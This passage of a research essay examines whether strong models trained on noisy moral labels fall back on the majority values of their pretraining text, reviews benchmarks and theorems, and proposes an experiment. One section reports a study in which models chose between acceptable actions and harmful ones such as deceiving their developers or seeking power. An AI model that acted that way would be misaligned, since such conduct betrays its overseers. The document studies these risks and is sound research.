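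| Items and answer key | Rater (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, intended value | 75 | 81.5 | 95 | 32.5 |
| Undisputed items only, either key | 75 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Disputed items only, intended value | 75 | 5 | 95 | −350 |
| All items, web-majority values | 67.5 | 95 | 95 | 100 |

Even when scored against the intended value, the student beats the rater by 6.5 points and recovers about a third of the gap. But the overall score hides a drop in accuracy on the disputed items, from 75 percent for the rater to 5 percent for the student. If disputed items make up a share d of the test, the student scores 0.95 − 0.9d overall, so it beats this rater whenever d is below about 22 percent.

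A student that always followed the majority would score 85 percent on the intended key, because it would get every undisputed item right and every disputed item wrong. A score clearly above that would show that the student had learned at least some of the intended value.

When scored against the majority key, the student appears to have recovered the whole gap, even though it abandoned the intended value. A student that had learned the rater's value and applied it correctly 95 percent of the time would score lower on that key, at 81.5 percent, for a PGR of about 51 percent.

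### How benchmark answer keys are made

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the ETHICS benchmark, which contains more than 130,000 scenarios. According to the paper, crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and labelled the short scenarios. In Alizadeh and colleagues' summary, workers had to pass a qualification test, several people relabelled each item, and the researchers discarded ambiguous items using thresholds such as agreement among four of five raters. The researchers also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

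The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95 percent of them agreed. The answer key for these scenarios is the forum's majority verdict, so a student that falls back on the majority values of the web should do well on them.

The paper reports that raters in India agreed with the benchmark's labels 93.9 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the verdicts aren't specific to three English-speaking countries. But if those raters saw only items that had passed the filter, we would expect high agreement.

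Norm Bank, the other main source of moral items, has a different kind of answer key. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues compiled it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) to train Delphi, a model that judges everyday situations. They took its 1.7 million examples from existing datasets and kept the original crowdworkers' judgements unchanged. About 87 percent of the examples derive from Social Chemistry, whose crowdworkers read situations from places such as Reddit and the Dear Abby advice column, then wrote rules of thumb, for instance that it's rude to run the blender at 5am.

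To produce yes-or-no items, Jiang and colleagues used largely automatic rules to reverse some of these judgements. "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no" as the correct answer. The claim that it's polite to quit a job with no notice looks like another reversal. If so, its official answer may come from a single crowdworker who wrote that quitting without notice is rude.

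Another 144,000 examples come from a collection of short stories. Crowdworkers received a norm from Social Chemistry and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it. Jiang and colleagues labelled the first action good and the second bad. A crowdworker who disagreed with the norm could not record that in the label.

Jiang and colleagues present Norm Bank as a description of what crowdworkers think, and don't claim that the verdicts are correct. They warn that a model trained on it can pick up prejudices the workers share. In the yes-or-no items, Delphi's task is to predict whether society in general agrees with a statement, and it matched the answer key on 92.8 percent of unseen examples. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, argues that we can't reasonably expect such a model to do more than mimic the population that supplied its labels.

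A student that falls back on pretraining may be mimicking a different population, the people who wrote its pretraining text. Crowdworkers and web authors probably agree on most everyday questions, so a student could score high on either benchmark whether it learned from the labels or from pretraining.

### What the filter removes

An agreement filter removes items on which raters disagree too much. For example, five raters might judge each item independently, with an item staying in the benchmark only if at least four give the same verdict.

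| Share of people who hold the majority view (%) | Chance that the item stays (%) |
|---|---|
| 95 | 98 |
| 80 | 74 |
| 60 | 42 |
| 50 | 38 |

This filter is milder than it sounds, since it keeps about two fifths of the items that split people 60 to 40. But when it keeps one, the majority's verdict becomes the official answer about four times out of five. The Reddit rule is much stricter. A post that splits readers 80 to 20 has almost no chance of reaching 95 percent agreement among 100 votes.

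Whether the filter keeps a disputed item depends on how many people share the intended value. If 40 percent of people think it is acceptable to quit without notice, the filter will probably remove the item. If only 5 percent do, the item will almost certainly stay, with "wrong" as the official answer, and a student that has learned the rater's view will lose points. Either way, the test score doesn't show fallback as a loss.

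Without the 150 disputed items, the student would score 95 percent on the remaining 850 items of the invented test, the same as a student that had learned the intended value.

ETHICS filters out low-agreement scenarios for good reasons. Low agreement can mean that a scenario is badly written or leaves out something important, and the benchmark is meant to test whether models know basic moral concepts. ETHICS does keep about 1,000 contentious posts as a separate set, but without labels. The filter becomes a problem when other researchers use the benchmark to measure improvement over a supervisor, because it has removed many of the cases where improvement differs from agreement with the majority.

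The remaining items may also be too easy. The interpretability team at EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with a student of eight billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. On three of the ETHICS datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999. The team excluded these datasets because PGR means little when there is hardly any gap to recover.

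This left only one of the four ETHICS datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. The team found that students beat their supervisors on all 21 remaining datasets, but this is very little evidence about morality. A nearly perfect score from such a small supervisor also suggests that fine-tuning on these datasets required little moral judgement. Perhaps the verdicts were obvious, or something in the wording or format revealed them.

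EleutherAI suggests that students improve on their supervisors because they start with a higher prior on the truth than on the supervisor's crude rules, even though the labels are stronger evidence for those rules. If the answer key records the majority view instead of the truth, the same explanation becomes the thesis that strong models fall back on the values of their pretraining data.

They also had students relabel their own training data and trained new students on the result. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. They expect many more rounds to make the student converge on whatever is most salient to it, whether or not it is relevant to the task. On a moral benchmark whose answer key follows the majority, this drift could look like steady progress.

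### What pretraining can supply

Burns and colleagues raised pretraining leakage, the presence of human answers in the pretraining text, as a caveat about models that may one day exceed human ability. Nobody has written down examples of superhuman performance for those models to train on. They might acquire the ability less directly, and it might then be harder to elicit with weak labels.

A moral verdict that a student reproduces from its pretraining text is correct only if it matches the intended value, whereas a fact such as "copper conducts electricity" is correct whatever its source. On moral tasks, leakage therefore affects what the gain means as well as how large it is.

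A second caveat from the same study is a reason to expect less fallback. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, whereas their students may not have had the concepts needed to imitate a small model's mistakes. Students may therefore imitate a supervisor's mistakes more often when the supervisor is a person. This could help the company with the unusual rater, because a student that can easily represent how a particular kind of person thinks may recognize the rater's view of employment as a coherent opinion, though it could also copy the rater's other biases.

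Demski argues that if weak labels only elicit what a model already has, the results can be no better than roughly the best of what the pretraining data contains, for alignment as well as for ability. They should also extend only to cases that the data covers. Demski allows that the way the network generalizes might take it somewhat further, since chatbots give useful answers to questions nobody has asked before, but the network need not generalize as humans do.

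Fallback alone would not reach this ceiling, because the best view in a corpus may not be the most common one. For example, a student model might be pretrained only on newspapers from a country where most writers defend slavery and a minority condemn it, then trained on labels from a careless abolitionist, with only a few items about slavery. Good enough labels could lead the student to the position in the abolitionists' articles. A student that fell back on the majority view would defend slavery, but make fewer slips than its rater on everything else. An answer key based on the judgments of that country's newspaper readers would probably count both the defense of slavery and the reduction in slips as improvements.

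In science, a model may be able to recognize the best sources in its corpus without help, because their claims fit together and agree with reported measurements. Moral writing offers fewer such clues. Many philosophers think there are moral facts, but *Justifiability and AI* says we have no "moral microscope" to observe them with. The paper adds that, in practice, people often treat the majority's beliefs as the moral facts, which it considers problematic.

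### Does disagreement with the supervisor show improvement?

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Researchers can measure this disagreement, called the misfit, without an answer key, so the result seems to offer a way to measure improvement without one too.

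In their model, pretraining gives the student a fixed representation of each item, and fine-tuning chooses a function that turns the representation into an answer. The available functions must form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also available. Training only a network's last linear layer satisfies this condition. The student chooses the function with the smallest average squared difference from the supervisor's answers. If some available function gives the correct answer to every item, then

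student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where all three quantities are average squared differences.

The proof is geometric and treats each function as a point. The available functions form a convex shape, and the supervisor may lie outside it. The student is the point in the shape nearest to the supervisor, so the angle at the student between the supervisor and any other point in the shape, including the target, is at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to target is then at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to target.

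Charikar and colleagues describe the misfit as the supervisor's erroneous knowledge, which the student has avoided learning. This assumes a single fixed target that defines what counts as an error. But the proof requires only that the student can represent the target, so the same inequality holds for every value the student can represent, including values that contradict one another.

Suppose the rater labels four nearly identical items about quitting without notice, where 0 means acceptable and 1 means wrong. The rater considers all four acceptable but slips once, so the labels are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The student can't distinguish the items, so it must give them all the same score. The score with the smallest squared error is 0.25, and the misfit is (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²)/4 = 0.1875.

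| Standard | Rater's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's value (all four acceptable) | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| The conventional value (all four wrong) | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |

The student has moved closer to both values by exactly the misfit, so we can't tell from the misfit which value it learned. Here it learned the rater's, since 0.25 is nearer to "acceptable" than to "wrong".

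The theorem also counts against fallback, because a student that meets its conditions can't end up further from the intended value than the rater was. Fallback can occur only if at least one condition fails. The student might be unable to represent the rater's value. A KL penalty, early stopping or the confidence loss might prevent it from fitting the labels as closely as possible. There might also be too few labels. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for finite data, but its error terms shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the error terms takes 16 times as many labels.

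When a condition of the theorem fails, the student can disagree with the supervisor and do worse. If the student ignored the four labels and labeled every item "wrong", its misfit would rise to 0.75, and its error by the rater's value would rise from 0.0625 to 1. Someone who knew only the misfit and assumed the theorem applied would mistake this for a large improvement.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. This supports the theorem for tasks with one accepted answer. They also suggest that a strong model could learn from several people while discarding each one's flaws, but on moral questions somebody first has to decide which views are flaws.

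### When the majority is the better judge

In the thousand-item example, the student gets 170 more undisputed items right than the rater and 105 fewer disputed ones. Judged by the intended value, the student does better overall unless a disputed item matters more than about 1.6 times as much as an undisputed one. The company might well give disputed items that much weight if it hired the rater for an unusual view of employment, but a company that mainly wants to avoid advice like feeding expired meat to a dog would probably be pleased with the student.

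There is also a classic argument for trusting majorities. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. For an odd number n of people who are each right with probability p, it is

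P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| Number of people | Majority is right if p = 0.75 (%) | Majority is right if p = 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 84 | 16 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 |
| 9 | 95 | 5 |

A majority vote of nine people as careless as the rater would get about 95 percent of the undisputed items right, the same as the student's score. A model trained on the opinions of many people could have the same advantage over a single rater, which is a reasonable basis for letting it override the rater's labels.

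The last column explains the disputed items. If each author in the corpus has only a 25 percent chance of giving the intended answer, a majority vote of nine authors is right 5 percent of the time, and adding more authors makes the result worse. So whether Condorcet's theorem supports fallback or counts against it depends on whether people tend to share the intended value.

Independence is also doubtful on the web, where people repeat one another. Suppose that on half of all questions people copy one influential writer, who is right 75 percent of the time, and judge the rest independently. Then the majority can't be right more than 87.5 percent of the time, however many people there are. Later versions of the theorem allow for some correlation between people's judgements, but Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are fundamentally in tension.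 For example, people who have read the same good discussion of debts may judge debts better but are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

In a book chapter with the same title, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct answer exists. Many people reject that assumption for moral questions. If the right answer is whatever most people believe, the vote defines it, and the theorem no longer gives a reason to trust the majority. If the right answer is the value the company intends, an objective standard exists, but web authors were never trying to meet it.

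*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines whether the argument can justify training on crowdsourced moral labels. The argument's supporters could point to face recognition, where crowdworkers label clear photographs and the system learns to identify blurred ones that no person can. Moral labels on easy cases might similarly teach a model to judge hard ones.

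Schuster and Kilov reply that engineers can check a face-recognition system against blurred photographs of known people, but nobody can independently verify a verdict on a controversial moral case. Pooling labels cancels incidental errors but not systematic ones. If most people wrongly believe that a self-driving car should endanger the old to protect the young, the model will learn that belief. Schuster and Kilov assume only that a reasonable person could think the belief is wrong and would then have no reason to accept the model's verdict.

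But a supervisor may want the majority view. A company that moderates a general discussion forum might ask one employee to label comments as rude or acceptable, hoping to predict what most users would think. The employee's unusual opinions are then errors, and a student that replaces them with the majority's does what the company wanted. In the thousand-item example, the majority key would be the right one and the 27.5-point gain would be real.

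Jiang and colleagues justify this approach by tracing Delphi's method to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for removing personal quirks and biases by finding patterns in many people's moral judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule widely held beliefs. Jiang and colleagues agree that a model built only from popular judgements needs such principles to correct prejudices its raters share.

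Even a company that wants the common view has to specify whose view it means, since the majority in web text may not be the majority among its users. If it wants users to accept the verdicts as a collective decision, it also has to answer Schuster and Kilov, who argue that crowdworkers who label examples are not voting in any meaningful sense, because they don't deliberate together and can't know what policy a model will derive from their answers. Their objection applies at least as strongly to the people who wrote web text, since they didn't know they were labelling anything.

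## What experiment could tell fallback from better judgement?

Researchers could test for fallback by pretraining two copies of a base model on text with different moral views, then training both on the same noisy labels. Both should give the same answers if they recover the value behind the labels, but if they fall back, their answers should diverge as the labels get worse, each moving towards the view in its own pretraining text. No published study appears to have run this full experiment, but several have run parts of it.

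### Two base models and one rater

The group could use the rater who thinks employees owe nothing beyond their paid hours. It would continue pretraining two copies of one open base model on different documents. One copy, the loyalty model, would train on text that treats quitting without notice or ignoring a manager's evening calls as letting people down, while the other, the contract model, would train on text that treats the same acts as ordinary choices. The two sets should match in length, style and subject so that only the moral position differs.

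Before any fine-tuning, the group should check that the two models disagree. It would give both models each test item in several wordings and with the answer options in both orders. It would then keep the employment items on which each model is consistent and the two give opposite answers. These are the disputed items, because the loyalty documents stand in for web-majority text here. The rest of the dataset would be everyday items on which both models agree, such as one about feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat.

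To label the items, the group would write down the rater's value as a principle and have several people apply it to every item. A program would then reverse some of the labels at random. Using a small language model as the supervisor instead would bring its pretraining defaults into the labels.

### A measure of fallback

The simplest measure is the share of disputed items on which the student gives its base model's answer after training on weak labels, minus the same share after training on clean labels. For the loyalty student, the base model's answer is "wrong".

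But on a yes-or-no item, every mistake about the rater's value counts as agreement with the loyalty model. A student that had merely become confused would therefore seem to be falling back. The contract student can correct for this, because its pretraining gives it no reason to answer "wrong". Let L be the share of disputed items that the loyalty student calls wrong, and C the share of the same items that the contract student calls wrong. Then

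fallback = (L after noisy labels − L after clean labels) − (C after noisy labels − C after clean labels).

These invented results show how the measure works when 40 percent of the labels are reversed:

| Training and outcome | L (%) | C (%) | Fallback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 8 | 4 | – |
| Noisy labels, value recovered | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Noisy labels, fallback | 70 | 6 | 60 |
| Noisy labels, scattered answers | 45 | 41 | 0 |

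The simple measure would give 37 points for the scattered answers, which looks like substantial fallback. Subtracting the contract student's change brings the figure to zero.

As in the thousand-item example, a student's overall accuracy could rise despite fallback, so the disputed items need their own score.

The group should also run the experiment in reverse, with labels based on the view that employees do owe notice. The contract student would then have to overcome the prior. If the loyalty student fell back in the original version but the contract student didn't in the reversed one, the cause might be a general tendency to answer "wrong".

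### How much noise, and how many labels?

Whether students fall back should depend on how much evidence the labels contain, so the experiment needs a range of conditions. It could use datasets of 1,000 and 4,000 labels, make 1, 4 or 16 percent of the items disputed, and reverse between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in steps of 10 percentage points. With two students and five repeats of each condition, this makes 360 short training runs. The repeats matter because a few chance errors can decide the outcome when disputed labels are scarce.

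The two-concept model predicts where fallback should stop. If the loyalty model starts with odds of 20 to 1 against the rater's view, it reaches even odds after about 4 disputed labels at an error rate of 20 percent, 9 at 30 percent and 37 at 40 percent. At 40 percent, we would therefore expect fallback with 10 disputed labels and recovery with 160. Fallback with 640 disputed labels and 20 percent errors would mean that pretraining influences the model much more strongly than the Bayesian explanation predicts. These predictions are rough because a model's odds on single items only approximate its odds between two moralities.

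Two of the conditions have 40 disputed labels each, out of 1,000 labels in one and 4,000 in the other. The evidence about employment is the same in both. If students fall back more in the larger dataset, they may be treating the rater's view as a mistake because it is rarer among the conventional verdicts.

### What useless labels do to an existing preference

At an error rate of 50 percent, the two-concept model predicts that the student keeps its prior. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this condition in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using opinion-poll questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. They rewrote questions in 25 ways and built eleven training sets, with the share of answers from one group ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

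One experiment started with eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on example answers to have different preferences, from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Every copy was then trained again on each mixture of Republican and Democratic answers, either by more fine-tuning or by DPO. Fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference, whatever it had been. DPO on a balanced mixture left the preferences close to what they had been, and the most partisan copies became balanced only when a clear majority of the new answers favoured the other party.

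Training on uninformative labels preserved the existing preference under DPO but erased it under ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result resembles the scattered answers in the invented table, and it counts against the idea that students simply keep their prior when labels are useless. A research group should test both training methods.

For some starting preferences, no mixture could balance the preference after adding GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers from the model and compares their rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that this provides little training signal when most samples choose the same option, which would also explain why GRPO is poor at correcting a one-sided model.

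These preferences came from earlier fine-tuning on the same questions, not from pretraining, and the retraining results concern only questions that the training sets covered. A view that a model learned from millions of pretraining documents might persist more strongly after training on balanced labels, or have more influence on questions the labels don't cover.

### Can researchers change the prior?

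Existing base models are a poor choice for this experiment. Ceron and colleagues deliberately chose corpora that don't overlap, but even these contain very similar political stances. The Llama and Gemma models that Christian and colleagues compared differ in their values, but nobody knows which pretraining documents caused the difference.

Changing the pretraining text avoids both problems. An early example is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), in which Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and social media. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the politics of the added text. The researchers then fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on the same hate-speech labels. Left-leaning versions were better at detecting hatred of groups such as black people, while right-leaning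 versions were better at detecting hatred of white people and men.

Those students had identical labels, so their different verdicts must have come from the added text. Fallback would produce this kind of difference, but the study didn't vary the error rate, so we can't tell whether worse labels would have made their verdicts differ more.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed what models read about AI systems. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. One version had most discussion of AI filtered out, and two others had about 1 percent of synthetic documents added, showing AI systems behaving either well or badly. The test asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers:

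| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the added documents (%) | Harmful choices, other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

All the models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training safety data was mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test was about risks like deception and power-seeking. The labels therefore gave little guidance on the tested questions, and the effect of pretraining persisted.

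In one exception to this pattern, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices after post-training than the ordinary model did. Apparently, documents about a subject can make a model easier to train on that subject later, whether they depict good or bad behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports something similar from a larger model. During midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from that earlier study. They then trained the copies to reason about maths and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction. On more realistic chat tests they showed no consistent difference, but both did at least as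 well as a copy trained on neither set. One explanation OpenAI offers is that the documents made alignment more salient, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

A group testing fallback should therefore train a third copy of its base model on employment documents that argue both sides equally. If the loyalty and contract students differ from the third in the same way, the position their documents took didn't cause the difference. The fading effect also suggests that a value added by midtraining may be too weak to serve as a prior after heavy reinforcement learning, so the group should check the models again after any such training.

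### Values that fine-tuning left out

*Value Drifts* leaves the contribution of pretraining to future work and refers readers to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who wrote a constitution, a list of numbered principles for an AI assistant. They then had a separate language model add short first-person comments to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, judging the text by those principles and citing the relevant ones by number. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only in midtraining. The largest had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

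The experiment that came closest to showing fallback removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article. A model pretrained without the comments never cited the missing article, which it had never seen. A model pretrained on the comments from the start still cited missing articles, on average at 21 percent of the usual rate. It applied a principle from pretraining in answers that its fine-tuning data didn't cover.

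A model can cite an article without acting on it, though, and the labels were missing rather than wrong. The standard fine-tuning answers also came from a model given the same constitution, so pretraining and post-training taught compatible values, while a test of fallback requires them to conflict. In the discussion under an earlier post, also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the researchers say they didn't test whether a model could become safer than the model that wrote its comments, which is the weak-to-strong question.

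The format of the labels could also hide a prior. The pretraining comments improved choices in moral dilemmas only when the fine-tuning answers resembled them in style and content. If the loyalty documents are essays and the labels are single words, the students might show no fallback because the labels are too unlike the essays to bring out the view in them. To check this, the group could add a sentence of explanation to some of the labels.

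The two pretraining studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from adding documents in the last 1 percent of training. In the larger models of Minder and colleagues, comments changed which values the model prioritized when they appeared from the start, but not when they appeared only in midtraining. On moral dilemmas about AI, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Tice and colleagues' documents described scenarios much like the test questions, so they may have needed less time to have an effect.

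It is still sensible to start with continued pretraining, because each full run in the first study took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor. But noisy labels may displace values added late more easily than values absorbed throughout pretraining. If the loyalty student recovers the rater's view easily, the group should repeat the main conditions with models trained on different data from the start.

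Another group could also start without pretraining new models, because both teams have released theirs. It could train an existing pair on noisy labels, such as the model with comments from the start and the one with none. It would need to find questions on which the two disagree and choose labels that contradict one model's answers.

### Controls

The target values should include one that is rare in the pretraining text, perhaps concern for farmed animals, because agreement with the majority can't explain a student's success in learning it. The experiment should first test whether a student can learn this value from clean labels. If it can't, its failure with noisy labels isn't evidence for or against fallback.

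Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, show how fragile such a value can be. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals, and it scored 60.2 percent on a test of how it reasons about animals. Fine-tuning on 5,000 general helpfulness examples lowered the score to 35.7 percent, while the score was 65.2 percent after fine-tuning on the same amount of coding data. They had no comparison model without the compassion documents, so the drop might not be a return to Llama's earlier values. The helpfulness-trained model also lost 33 points on the test's control questions, which suggests its answers got worse in general. The everyday items in the fallback experiment therefore have to be the same for every student.

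The experiment also needs a condition with systematic errors, at the same error rate as one of the random conditions. For example, if a fifth of the everyday items mention a relative, the program could reverse the labels on only those items and leave the employment labels unchanged. A student that copies its supervisor would misjudge new items about relatives. Fallback on employment shouldn't increase, because the evidence about employment is intact. If it increases as much as it does with 20 percent random errors, bad labels must be disrupting training in some more general way.

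The group should also repeat the experiment after giving both copies the same chat training, to check whether forgetting that training could be mistaken for fallback. Minder and colleagues found that further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all their chat models, and that mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples recovered most of what was lost. If mixing in some of the chat data also removes the apparent fallback, it was caused by the models forgetting their chat training.

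Researchers who control the pretraining text can more easily rule out memorization of test items. They can search the corpus for each item, write new items after the corpus is fixed, and check whether the base model completes an item word for word when shown the first half. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for 1,503 of their test questions. Their models improved about as much on those questions as on the others, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

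Finally, a student's yes-or-no answers may not match what it writes at length, as the experiment with the shipping charter showed. The group could use a model to classify free-text answers, as Bhatia and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o's classifications in 93 percent of 25,000 cases. If the loyalty student marks quitting without notice as acceptable but still calls it a betrayal in its free-text answers, the labels have changed its verdicts without replacing the view it learned in pretraining.
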